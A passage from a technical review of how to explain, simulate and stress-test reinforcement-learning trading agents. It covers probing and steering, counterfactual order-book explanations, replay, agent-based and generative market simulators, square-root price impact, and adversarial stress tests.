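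Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their original findings, which had passed common checks such as tests on later periods. Inputs and labels overlapped in every period, so these checks could not reveal the problem. A few features did follow a financial stress index that was not an input, with correlations of up to 0.79. The network also had no skill at predicting returns on new data, so training may have done little to make it represent regimes. The study is therefore stronger evidence about faulty testing than about what a successful trading network would contain.

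### From market models to trading policies

Mohl and colleagues' network predicts the orders other traders will send, and Roy and colleagues' network predicts returns, but neither chooses orders. A trading policy must also account for its inventory, remaining time and the effect of its own orders, and its training rewards results rather than accurate predictions. Neither study shows that such a policy contains the same information as these networks or uses it in the same way.

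To find out, developers would have to run the probes on the policy itself and choose quantities that it has to work out from its inputs. If queue imbalance is already an input, they learn almost nothing by finding it in the first layer. A policy that receives only the current book cannot track order flow over 500 messages, however well it is trained. Running the same probes on an untrained policy and on the raw inputs would show whether training had added anything.

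Steering would then have to change the orders. If developers push the activations towards "heavy selling", they might expect an agent tasked with selling shares to sell faster, and random pushes of the same size should not have that effect. A very large push can give misleading results because it may put the network into an internal state that no market would produce. Mohl and colleagues suspect that this happened in their volatility test, where large pushes in arbitrary directions also made the price forecasts less certain.

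Finally, developers would have to hold the probe and the steering direction fixed, then test both in a market regime that was not used to train either the policy or the probe. If the same steering makes the agent sell faster in calm markets but has no effect when the spread is ten ticks, the explanation from calm markets does not apply at that spread.

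## Finding the change in the market that would change the order

Developers can look for the smallest change to the market state that would have made the agent place a different order. The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "the agent would have sold instead of buying if another 101 shares had been on offer". Unlike steering, which changes the numbers inside a network, this method leaves the network unchanged.

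### Searching for the nearest state

Let *s* be the present state, π(*s*) the action the policy chooses there, and *P* the set of states the search may use. The search looks for

*s*\* = argmin_{*s*′ ∈ *P*} *d*(*s*, *s*′), subject to π(*s*′) ≠ π(*s*)

where *d* measures the distance between two states. In words, *s*\* is the nearest permitted state in which the policy acts differently.

For an order book, *P* has to leave out impossible books, such as those with a negative queue length or a bid at or above the ask. Inputs that depend on one another also have to agree, so if the search lengthens a queue, it must recompute the queue imbalance.

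A simple example is the rule that Dispoto and colleagues extracted from a trading policy, in which the agent buys if the bid size exceeds the ask size and sells if it is smaller. If 500 shares are waiting at the bid and 400 at the ask, the agent buys.

| Change to the book | Bid size | Ask size | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | Buy |
| Sellers offer 101 more shares | 500 | 501 | Sell |
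| Buyers withdraw 101 shares | 399 | 400 | Sell |
| Buyers withdraw 50 and sellers offer 51 more | 450 | 451 | Sell |
| The spread widens from 1 tick to 20 | 500 | 400 | Buy |

If *d* adds up the changes in shares, the three changes that flip the order are equally near, at 101. If *d* is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), the mixed change is nearest, at about 71. A person would probably understand a change to one queue more easily, so developers may also want the search to change as few inputs as possible. To compare shares with ticks or seconds, they have to scale each input, for example by how much it usually varies. The scale they choose can determine whether the explanation involves a change in the queues or in time.

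They also have to decide what counts as a different action. If an agent can order any number of shares, a change from 120 to 121 satisfies the formula but explains very little. Searching for the nearest state in which the agent would double its order might be more useful.

Another common constraint keeps the new state close to the training data. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) lists it among the constraints used in work on classifiers, where it keeps the examples realistic. Developers who want to learn about unseen markets should leave this constraint out and mark which of the resulting states resemble past data.

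### What an auditor learns

An auditor can tell from the first flip in the table that the ask queue matters and that the decision was close. If there had been 5,000 shares at the bid instead of 500, the order would have flipped only with 4,601 more shares at the ask. A close decision is not necessarily important, though, since the two orders may be worth almost the same.

The auditor also learns how cheaply another trader could change the agent's order. Someone could offer 101 shares at the ask, wait for the agent to sell, and cancel the offer. If nobody bought the shares in the meantime, this would cost almost nothing. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) studied this kind of weakness by testing three trading agents, including an industrial one, against an adversary.

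To show that the spread is irrelevant, the auditor has to hold the queues fixed and vary the spread, because the nearest state alone doesn't show this. The auditor can do this quickly by reading a written rule, but has to test a neural network at every spread, and the answer could differ for other queue sizes.

The nearest state that would change the order also does not reveal the agent's goals. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts goals among the influences that state-based explanations leave out. For example, the search might find that a market maker would have stopped selling if its inventory had been smaller. It would not show whether the agent sold because of the reward's inventory penalty or because it had learned to expect a price fall.

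### Generating states from examples

When an agent has only a few inputs, a computer can try many small changes to them and keep the smallest one that changes the order. This is much harder when there are thousands of inputs and most combinations of their values make no sense. Researchers first faced this problem in video games, where the state is an image.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing method that changes pixels directly. It either left the image as it was or filled it with specks like snow. They therefore searched in a compressed version of the agent's internal activations. Starting from the point *z*₀ that represents the present image, they looked for a point *z* that minimizes

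‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − π(*a*′|*z*))

The first term keeps *z* close to its starting point, and the second falls as the alternative action *a*′ becomes more probable. A generative network trained on images from the game then produces the changed image. In a submarine game, it once mistakenly produced an image with two submarines, although no training image contained more than one. The equivalent mistake in an order book might be a bid above the ask.

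Olson and colleagues tested the explanations on 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. The participants watched two agents with almost equal scores play Space Invaders and had to say which was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship. Half the participants then saw generated images, and the other half saw the most similar real images in which the agent acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded frames.

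| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest real images | 63% | 47% |

The fall in the second group could be due to chance, but the real images clearly didn't help. Many differed from the original in several ways at once, which hid the reason for the change in action. A search through past order books would have the same weakness. If the spread were 15 ticks and no past spread had exceeded six, every book it returned would be real, but none would be close to the current one.

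Good results with users do not prove that the explanations are correct. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed generated images back to five game-playing agents, including the two from the earlier study. The images from Olson and colleagues' method produced the intended action in only 17–28% of cases. Huber and colleagues suggest that people could still find the faulty agent because, if the ship never changes in any image, it is easy to guess that the agent ignores it, even if the images are wrong about everything else.

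Their own method groups states by the action the agent takes and learns to translate states from one group to another, much as image software turns horses into zebras. The agent took the intended action in 46–70% of the generated states. In a user study, participants identified what was most important to the strategies of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They averaged 1.65 correct answers out of three with these explanations and 0.8 without any. But the explanations did not make them better at choosing which agent would score more or survive longer, or more satisfied. Developers of a trading agent can at least avoid the false examples by running the policy on every generated state and discarding those that do not change the order.

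### Searching through reachable states

A state can look similar to the agent's current one and still be hard to reach from it. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with the researcher Jasmina Gajcin, warns that explanations may therefore suggest similar situations that the agent cannot reach. Suppose an execution agent has 400 shares left to sell, and the search finds that it would send a larger order with 450 left. The numbers are close, but the agent cannot take back shares it has sold, so it could have 450 left only if it had sold 50 fewer earlier.

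*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER, which searches for states the agent can reach through its own actions. One version looks at what could happen next, and another at what the agent could have done earlier. The test agent used 38 inputs to move bicycles between five docking stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme.

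GANterfactual-RL broke a basic constraint, such as a station's capacity, in 18% of cases because it did not account for how the inputs depend on one another. RACCER's states were all plausible because they came from the simulator, but finding each one took between 35 seconds and three minutes. GANterfactual-RL needed less than a millisecond after many hours of training. RACCER would be too slow for a trader watching an agent that acts every second, but an auditor reviewing yesterday's orders could wait. RACCER can also find only states that its simulator produces, so if the simulator never produced wide spreads, no explanation would involve them.

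### Changing a sequence of orders

Sometimes developers want to explain a bad result instead of a single order. If an agent reaches the deadline with 200 shares unsold, they may want to know which changes to its earlier orders would have prevented this. Saulières counted only six works that compare an agent's actions with an alternative sequence.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) starts from a failure and searches for a similar sequence of actions that avoids it under the same random events. Among such sequences, the search selects for those that make few, small changes to recent actions and still avoid the failure when the random events differ.

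ACTER found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes in a highway-driving simulator and for all 62 plant deaths in a farming simulator. The highway alternatives scored an average of 0.85 for avoiding a crash when other drivers behaved differently. In the farming task, the corresponding score under different weather was zero, so each alternative explained one past failure but was poor advice for the future.

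Gajcin and Dusparic then showed 60 people examples of crashes. One group saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other saw only which action to change. When shown new crashes without explanations, the two groups identified the action to change about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and corrected the failure in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases. The first group felt more confident that they understood the agent. A persuasive alternative could likewise make a risk manager more confident in a trading agent without improving their understanding of it.

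Dong and colleagues deal with actions that can take any value, such as an insulin dose or an order size. They look for a sequence that earns more total reward than the original while keeping this distance small:

*D* = Σ_i |*a*_i − *a*′_i| / (|*a*_i| + δ)

Here *a*_i is an original action, *a*′_i is its replacement, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If an agent sold 100 shares in each of three intervals and the alternative is to sell 150, 100 and 50, *D* is about 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.

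The method was tested on a diabetes simulator and a spacecraft-landing task. In the landing task, it found a better sequence for 81% of the test trajectories, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. The search can also follow fixed rules, such as a doctor's prescription, and a broker could use this for trading limits. But when a rule dictated the action in some landing states, the success rate fell to 31%. The better sequences come from a newly trained policy, so they show how the result could have improved, but not why the original agent acted as it did.

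*Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh and Srivatsan R, 2023) finds the smallest change to the policy itself that would raise or lower its performance to a chosen level.

Other questions are less precise, such as "what if the agent had been more cautious?" Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to turn them into simulator runs. For a more cautious or more aggressive agent, the system replaces each action *a*_t with

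*a*′_t = *a*′_{t−1} + α(*a*_t − *a*′_{t−1})

where a low α makes the actions change more slowly. If a trading agent sold 100 shares in the last interval and now wants to sell 200, an α of 0.3 reduces the new order to 130. The system can also write and run a different policy, such as a simple on-off rule.

Kim and colleagues tested it on an agent that controlled the water levels in four connected tanks. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right kind of explanation for up to 97.5% of 90 questions. One question was about a water level that briefly moved the wrong way before reaching its target. In the simulation, the opposite actions fixed this in one tank but made it worse in another. The researchers did not test whether such answers help people understand the agent.

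### Few tests outside games, and none on a trading policy

Gajcin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only in simplified settings, such as Atari games and gridworlds (small grids on which an agent moves between squares). The highway, diabetes and water-tank tests show that this claim is slightly too strong, as does the simulated mobile-phone network in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*. But none of these tests involved a market, and no one seems to have published a test of a nearest-state search on a learned trading policy.

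*Combining Deep Learning on Order Books with Reinforcement Learning for Profitable Trading* (2023) comes close. It mapped the action values of several agents across a range of price forecasts to see which forecasts made them switch between short and long positions. The forecast for the first time horizon had the most influence. Such a map can show where a decision changes, but the paper does not search for the nearest possible order book that would change it. Portelli (2026), in *Enhancing transparency and interpretability in AI-driven algorithmic trading*, combines feature attribution, surrogate policies and a breakdown of the reward with explanations written by a language model. Wang and Ventre call their generated order-book paths counterfactual too, but the paths describe alternative markets and do not explain a policy's choices.

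Trading agents with few inputs should be easier to search than video games, since ordinary code can check whether an order book is possible. The search is harder for agents that observe many price levels or remember past order flow, because it has to produce a consistent history of orders as well as a consistent book.

### What the market would have done next

In the example with 500 shares at the bid, the agent would have sold if 501 shares had been on offer instead of 400. The search tests only the policy's response to one state, so it cannot predict what would have happened next or whether the sale would have made money. Other traders might have seen the longer ask queue and sold too, and the agent's own sale would have filled some of the waiting buy orders. A few seconds later, the bid queue might have been the longer one again, and the agent might have bought the shares back.

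ACTER and TalkToAgent also run the alternative actions in a simulator. For a trading agent, replaying a recorded day could not fully replace the simulator, because the other traders in the recording cannot respond to the agent's changed orders.

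## Simulated markets that respond to the agent

A replay simulator lets the agent trade in a recorded market day, but the recorded traders cannot react to what it does. If the agent buys 400 shares at 10:05 and another 400 a second later, it pays the recorded price both times, so it can wrongly learn that large, rapid purchases are cheap.

Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LOB-Bench*, point out that replaying recorded data assumes the agent's orders are small and far enough apart to have no market impact. This assumption fails for large or frequent orders. Adding more recorded days does not help, because the recordings don't contain the market's reaction to the agent's orders.

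### Departing from the recorded day

Vyetrenko and Xu trained their tree-based agent in a replay simulator that departs from history after a relatively large market order. Let *o* be the size of the order, *v* the quantity waiting at the best price on the other side of the book, and *C* a fixed threshold:

- If *v*/*o* > *C*, the simulator shows the next recorded book as usual.
- If *v*/*o* ≤ *C*, it skips ahead to the next time that the price moved against the agent or another trader sent a market order in the same direction.

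Suppose *C* is 3 and 600 shares are on offer at 101. If the agent buys 100 shares, the ratio of shares on offer to shares bought is 6, and nothing changes. If it buys 300, the ratio is 2, which is below *C*. If the recorded ask rose to 102 eight seconds later, the agent then faces that price immediately, and the simulation rejoins history after eight seconds. Vyetrenko and Xu choose *C* and the simulator's other settings so that simulated trading costs resemble real ones.

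The rule makes large orders more expensive, but only roughly, since an order for 300 shares causes the same jump as an order for 600. Every price comes from the same recorded day, so a long series of purchases can only bring forward price rises that happened anyway. If prices were falling that day, the next recorded purchase may even have been at a lower price.

Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data*, let the simulator jump to any suitable moment of the day. Let *X*_t be the state of the book at time *t*, and let *X̃*_{t+1} be its state after the agent's order. The simulator looks for another time *t*′ at which

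*X*_{t′} = *X*_t and *X*_{t′+1} = *X̃*_{t+1}

and continues from there. For example, if the agent adds a buy order at 10:05, the simulator might find that someone added a similar order to a similar book at 14:20. What follows is then the market's real behaviour after such an order.

Exact matches are rare, so Ragel and Challet match only the spread, the sign of the queue imbalance, and the types of order-book changes the agent causes. They tested the method on market makers, using four days of trading in shares of the oil company Total on the Paris exchange in January 2016. For each day and each method, they trained 48 agents, then tested them on the other three days. The table shows the average gain per decision.

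| Training method | Tested in recorded order | Tested with time travel |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded order | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Time travel | 6.1 | 13.2 |

In each test, the agents trained with the method used in that test did better, so the agents learned different behaviour from the two methods. Ragel and Challet suggest that ordinary replay makes market making look harder than it is. But a larger gain in a simulator is not evidence that the simulator is more accurate, and they did not compare either method with live trading.

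The matching is also coarse. It treats a bid queue of 501 shares against an ask queue of 500 as having the same imbalance as 5,000 against 100, because only the sign is compared. It also ignores what happened earlier, so a jump can cut off another trader's metaorder halfway through. If the spread never reached 15 ticks on the recorded day, neither time travel nor the 2019 rule can produce a spread that wide.

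### Markets made of simulated traders

Agent-based simulators replace recorded market data with a population of artificial traders. One might buy whenever the price falls below its estimate of fair value, another might follow trends, and a third might make a market. If the agent buys heavily, the price rises and the trend followers buy too. Market impact arises from the traders' rules, so the designer doesn't have to specify it separately. Dicks and Gebbie trained their table-based execution agents in a market of this kind.

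*M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach from the artificial stock markets of the 1990s to ABIDES, a platform with realistic exchange protocols and message delays. In some recent versions, the traders are language models that respond to news and company fundamentals.

Developers can test an agent in unseen conditions by changing the population of simulated traders. For example, they can remove half the market makers or add a trader designed to exploit the agent. But realistic rules for these traders are difficult to choose, and Nagy and colleagues call these models notoriously hard to calibrate. Public market data list orders without their owners, so developers cannot read the traders' rules directly from the record. Two populations might produce the same average spread and volatility but react very differently to a large order.

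### Generating the market one order at a time

A generative simulator learns from the stream of messages sent to an exchange, much as a language model learns from text. It usually works in four steps:

1. A network takes in recent orders and the state of the book.
2. It gives a probability for each possible next message, and the simulator draws one.
3. A matching program applies the message to the book, as an exchange would.
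4. The message joins the network's input, and the process repeats.

Developers put a trading agent into this market by inserting its orders into the stream, so that the network's later predictions depend on them. Zhang and colleagues trained M3 on about 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese stocks. *MarS*, a similar simulator from Microsoft Research Asia (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has a second network that generates the overall pattern of orders for each minute.

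Errors can build up because the network's output becomes its input. A slightly unrealistic order produces a slightly unrealistic order book, which makes the next order less realistic still. Zhang and colleagues limit one form of this feedback by measuring prices from the day's opening price instead of the current mid-price, so that drift in the simulated mid-price does not carry over into the price of every later order.

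LOB-Bench tests how closely the output of such simulators resembles real data by comparing the distributions of statistics such as the spread, the queue imbalance and the time between messages. One measure divides the values into bins and takes half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. If the spread is one tick in 70% of real books and 60% of generated ones, and two ticks in the rest, this measure is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

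LOBS5, a network trained on data from 2022, was the best of the five generators that Nagy and colleagues tested. Every model's errors grew with the length of the simulation. LOB-Bench also measures how far the mid-price moves, on average, after a single order or cancellation. For Google's shares, the simulated curves of these average moves differed from the real ones by an average of 2.45 ticks for LOBS5 and 126 for another network, RWKV-6. This tests reactions to single events in the generated stream, whereas an execution agent sends many orders in the same direction.

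Li and colleagues also trained an execution agent inside MarS to buy a large quantity within five minutes. During training, its prices went from 6 basis points (0.06%) worse than those of a simple schedule to between 2 and 6 basis points better. But they measured this improvement in MarS itself, so the agent may have learned something about the simulator that is not true of the market.

MarS also fits some market conditions better than others. Li and colleagues compared its spreads with real ones around known cases of market manipulation in China. On a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical, their overlap was above 0.87 in normal periods and dropped significantly during the manipulation.

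### Choosing the market's conditions

Developers who want to test an agent in a volatile market need some control over what the simulator generates. MarS provides this by generating several candidates for the next minute and keeping the one that best fits the requested scenario. In one test, Li and colleagues used it to reproduce a recorded price path. This control raised the correlation between the simulated and recorded paths from 0.23 to 0.47, but the correlation fell to 0.33 when the market also had to respond to injected orders. Imposing a scenario therefore involves a trade-off with letting the agent influence the market.

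DiffLOB, the order-book generator by Wang and Ventre, puts control first. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from recorded examples. To generate a new path, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the recent book and four requested conditions for the next 32 seconds:

- Trend is the total change in the mid-price.
- Volatility is the standard deviation of its one-second changes.
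- Liquidity is the quantity waiting at the first ten price levels on each side.
- Imbalance compares the quantities on the two sides, as queue imbalance does, but over all ten levels.

Wang and Ventre trained a separate model for each of their three stocks on data from 16 trading days in February 2023, with one snapshot of the order book per second. They used one more day for tuning and two for testing.

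They first tested realism by giving the model the conditions that actually followed and comparing its paths with the real ones. One measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For Amazon's prices, it was 0.05, compared with 0.21 when they removed the part of the network that enforces the requested conditions.

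The second test imposed extreme conditions and compared the results with real periods in the top or bottom 20% for each condition. The table gives the distances for Amazon. The comparison model is a conditional GAN, in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data.

| Imposed condition | DiffLOB | Conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Strong upward trend | 0.44 | 0.05 |
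| Strong downward trend | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| High volatility | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Low volatility | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| High liquidity | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Low liquidity | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| High imbalance | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Low imbalance | 0.14 | 0.30 |

DiffLOB did well for liquidity, imbalance and high volatility. For a strong trend, it moved prices in the right direction, but their distribution was far from the real one. A developer testing an agent in a sustained fall would do better with the GAN. The conditions were also only moderately extreme, since by this definition one period in five has high volatility, so the results provide little evidence about a crash.

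The third test was whether the generated paths improved forecasts. Wang and Ventre trained forecasting models on real data, with or without generated paths for extreme conditions, and tested them on data from March 1, 2023. For the periods when Amazon's price fell most, adding the generated paths raised the share of correct forecasts of its direction from 6% to 29%. For the periods when the price rose most, the share fell from 98% to 94%. Forecasts of extreme liquidity improved in five of six cases, but in three of the six they remained worse than always guessing the average.

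DiffLOB produces snapshots of the order book instead of individual orders, under conditions fixed in advance, so its markets do not react to an agent. If an agent buys 400 shares in one of its volatile markets, the next snapshot is the same as if the agent had done nothing. DiffLOB can therefore supply unfamiliar books for checking single decisions, such as whether the agent obeys the spread rule, but it cannot measure what a series of large orders would cost.

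### The square-root law

To judge whether a simulated market reacts correctly, developers need to know how real markets react to large orders. The usual reference is the square-root law:

*I* = σ*Y*(*Q*/*V*)^β, with β ≈ 0.5

Here *I* is the expected price change by the end of a metaorder, σ is the stock's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the metaorder and *V* is the day's trading volume. The amplitude *Y* is about 0.5 in real markets.

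For example, suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of one million shares. A metaorder for 10,000 shares is 1% of the daily volume, so its impact is 2% × 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.1%, or 10 basis points. Doubling a metaorder multiplies its impact by 2^β, which is 1.41 when β is 0.5 and 2 when β is 1. The table compares impact under the two exponents, assuming both give the same impact for the smallest order.

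| Size of metaorder | Impact if β = 0.5 | Impact if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | 10 basis points | 10 basis points |
| 20,000 shares | 14 basis points | 20 basis points |
| 40,000 shares | 20 basis points | 40 basis points |

One explanation for the lower exponent is that other traders refill the queues that the metaorder uses up. Each child order's effect on the price partly fades before the next one arrives, so 100 child orders move the price much less than 100 times as far as one. The same refilling brings the price part of the way back after the metaorder ends. In real markets, the impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the metaorder's duration, and to about half after ten times that duration.

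Two simulators had appeared to reproduce the law. Li and colleagues injected metaorders into MarS in equal slices over time and found that their impacts followed a square root. In *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*, Bodor and Carlier (2025) found an exponent of 0.55 in a simulator that generates orders based on the state of the queues.

But a metaorder moves the price both by removing the best orders from the book and by changing what other traders do next. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, point out that neither experiment separated these two effects. A simulator could show some impact even if its artificial traders ignored the agent.

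### Injecting 100 orders into five generators

Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five neural generators with 55 to 120 million parameters. Two used Mamba-3, the design that Mohl and colleagues probed for signs of order flow. All five were trained only to predict the next message, using 2022–2025 data on eight large U.S. stocks. The tests used January 2026 data for four of those stocks (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) and the games company Electronic Arts, which was not in the training data.

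Each test metaorder consisted of 100 market orders of the stock's median size. For AMD this meant 100 orders of about 20 shares. Between one order and the next, the generator produced about 400 messages of its own, so that the metaorder made up 10% of all market orders. A full run took about 40,000 messages. The researchers made 1,024 runs of buying and 1,024 of selling for each stock and generator, spread over 20 trading days, and calculated the impact as

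*I* = ½(*I*_buy − *I*_sell)

This removes any drift unrelated to the metaorder. If the price rises by 30 ticks when the metaorder buys and falls by 10 when it sells, the impact is 20 ticks and the upward drift is 10.

They then repeated every run with the same starting data and random seeds, but hid the metaorder from the generator. The orders still traded in the simulated exchange, but the messages and book that the generator received contained no trace of them, so any impact in this "blind" run was mechanical. The method of Leclère and colleagues also keeps the randomness the same in both runs.

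All five generators reacted on all five stocks. The table gives the range across the generators. Its last column shows how many times larger the peak impact was when the generator received the orders than when it did not.

| Stock | Exponent | Amplitude *Y* | Visible impact / blind impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 9–18 |
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 5–26 |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 3–26 |
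| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 | 8–23 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 13–38 |
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | not observable |

The networks had therefore learned to react to a metaorder without being trained to, but they reacted too strongly. On AMD, the amplitude was 4 to 17 times the real value. It was far higher still on Electronic Arts, so the simulated reaction was least realistic for the stock the generators had not been trained on. The 95% interval for every exponent was above 0.5.

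Checks supported the measuring procedure. It found no impact law on any stock in an unchanged replay, which cannot react. When the researchers planted known exponents in real data, the procedure recovered them with a small downward bias, so the true exponents may be higher than those in the table.

In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the price recovered after a metaorder. They injected ten orders, then let the market run for ten times as long as the metaorder had taken. On AMD, four of the generators ended with an impact 15% to 36% above its level at the end of the metaorder. The fifth ended 12% below, but its price also tended to fall by 127 ticks without any injected orders, so the fall was not evidence of recovery. No generator showed a credible recovery on any stock. For comparison, two simple simulators programmed to include a recovery ended 11% and 19% below the peak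 on AMD.

Nigmatulin and colleagues suggest that the generators do not refill the order book enough, and tentatively attribute this to short memory. Three of the five generators were trained on windows of 500 messages. On AMD, child orders are 400 messages apart, so such a window contains one or two of the metaorder's 100 orders. The other two generators used windows of 4,000 messages and failed the same tests, but those windows cover only a tenth of the metaorder, so the explanation remains untested.

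Simulators that more closely resembled real data did not reliably react more realistically. For Google, simulators that scored better on one of LOB-Bench's measures tended to have exponents closer to 0.5 (rank correlation 0.54), but for Microsoft they tended to have exponents further from 0.5 (−0.71). A developer who chose a simulator by its resemblance to real data could therefore end up with one of the worse ones for testing large orders.

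Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that today's generators "remain unsuitable as environments for execution agents" as long as their impact has the wrong shape and does not decay. The evidence is strong for the five networks they tested, but they did not test MarS or M3, whose largest versions have more than a billion parameters. They also used only market orders, a single rate of trading, and one month of data from one exchange.

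### How the wrong impact can reward a bad schedule

The total cost of a metaorder is its size multiplied by its average impact on the execution price, so it grows with *Q*^(1+β). Suppose a client could buy everything today at an impact cost of $1,000, or buy half today and half tomorrow. Assume the first half no longer affects the price tomorrow, and the client treats the extra risk of waiting overnight as a $400 cost.

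| | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything today | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Impact cost of two halves | $707 | $500 |
| Two halves plus overnight risk | $1,107 | $900 |

Waiting appears to cost $100 less in a simulator with an exponent of 1, but it costs $107 more in a market that follows the square-root law. If some impact lasted overnight in the real market, waiting would cost even more. Setting the amplitude too high strengthens the simulator's bias toward waiting, because it overstates the cost of impact relative to the risk of waiting.

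A simulator in which the price does not recover after the agent trades can reward the agent for pushing the price. Suppose an agent buys steadily and has raised the price by 10 ticks when it finishes. If impact grows with exponent β during the purchase, the agent pays on average 10/(1 + β) ticks above the starting price, ignoring the spread. With the square-root law, this is 6.7 ticks. When the price falls back to two-thirds of its peak increase, it is also 6.7 ticks above the start, so the agent has gained nothing.

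One of the generators had an exponent of 0.66 on AMD, and its impact ended at 119% of the level it had reached when buying stopped. If the same figures applied here, the agent would pay an average of 6.0 ticks above the starting price and then hold shares valued 11.9 ticks above it. A reward that values the inventory at the mid-price would credit the agent with 5.9 ticks per share for moving the market. Training would encourage purchases that earn nothing in a real market.

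Inaccurate price impact in a simulator also distorts checks of the agent's behaviour. The 100-order metaorder moved AMD's simulated price by 17 to 70 basis points in the neural generators, but by no more than 11 in any of the simpler simulators. If developers required that a metaorder never move the price by more than 15 basis points, this one would fail in every neural generator and pass in every simpler simulator.

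### Writing the impact into the simulator

Developers can also specify the market's reaction themselves. In *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II*, Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025) built an artificial market entirely from metaorders. Each metaorder has a random starting time, direction and number of child orders, and the price is the sum of the effects of all past child orders. Later child orders in a metaorder have smaller effects than earlier ones, and every effect fades slowly. With their central setting, a child order's effect falls to half its initial size after 15 average gaps between trades, and to a quarter after 255.

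These rules give the market a square-root impact and a gradual recovery by design. The simulated data also reproduced patterns that the researchers had not built in directly, such as how the correlation between order flow and price changes depends on the weight given to large orders. Maitrier and colleagues describe the model as transparent and needing very little computation, and they suggest combining it with a more detailed generator trained on market data.

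An execution agent could use such a market to learn how fast to trade, but not where to place its limit orders, because the model has no order book. The model's impact law also describes average behaviour in past markets. In a crash, buyers may vanish and a large sale may move the price several times further than usual. The simulator will not reproduce this unless developers change the law.

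## Stress tests and the search for conditions in which the agent fails

A stress test runs the agent under severe conditions. Market records contain several real crashes, which a simulator may not reproduce, so developers can begin by replaying one that came after the agent's training data. They can also use a computer to search for the market conditions that hurt the agent most.

### One share in March 2020

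In *Navigating Black Swan Events in Algorithmic Trading* (2023), Villamarín Díaz and Guerrero-Mosquera trained agents on earlier data and tested them on the crash of March 2020. The agents traded one stock, JPMorgan Chase, and could buy, sell or do nothing each day. They observed their own holdings and three indicators of recent price movements. Dividing each of these four values into ten bins gave up to 10,000 states, while the study's full price record, from 2000 to 2022, has only about 5,800 trading days.

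Four of the five learning algorithms stored their values in a table, and the fifth, a deep Q-network (DQN), used a neural network. The benchmarks were buying and holding the share and following a hand-written rule based on the same indicators. The reward was +1 for a profit and −1 for a loss, so training penalized a 10% loss no more than a 0.1% loss.

In the training period, the DQN had a Sharpe ratio of 4.75, compared with 0.60 for the hand-written rule and 0.11 for buying and holding. In a later test period, its ratio fell to −1.47, while the table-based agents still beat both benchmarks. In the crash, none of the five agents beat either benchmark. Buying and holding did best, with a ratio of 0.22, and Q-learning did worst, with −0.58.

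The paper also reports that every strategy lost money in the crash. A strategy can lose money and still have a positive Sharpe ratio when prices swing widely. For example, a fall of 50% followed by a rise of 60% gives an average return of +5%, but the investor has lost a fifth of the money.

One crisis is enough to show that an agent can fail. A success would have been much weaker evidence of reliability, because after one run without failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95%. A single month has only about 22 trading days, so one lucky position could decide the result. An agent might also do well in March 2020 because it had learned to buy after sharp falls, which would be ruinous in a year-long decline.

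### The limit decides the result

To look beyond recorded crises, developers can write the stress test as a search:

max_*x* *L*(π, *x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ ε

Here *x*₀ is a recorded or simulated market path, *x* is an altered version of it, *L* is the loss of the policy π on the altered path, and *d* is the distance between the two paths. The limit ε determines which markets count as plausible.

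Suppose an agent has to buy 1,000 shares and the search may change only the spread. Without a limit, the search can widen the spread to a million ticks and report an enormous loss, which is useless. If the limit is six ticks, the widest spread in training, the search returns a market much like those the agent has already seen. If the limit is 15 ticks, the search will probably return 15 ticks, so the developers who set the limit have largely set the result.

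*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) measures how much the limit matters for a policy that hedges an option in a simulated market. The search calculates how the loss changes with each price, moves the prices a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats. It pulls the paths back whenever they exceed the limit. The loss in the table is an average over the policy's worst outcomes.

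| Limit | Hedging loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | – |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 137% |
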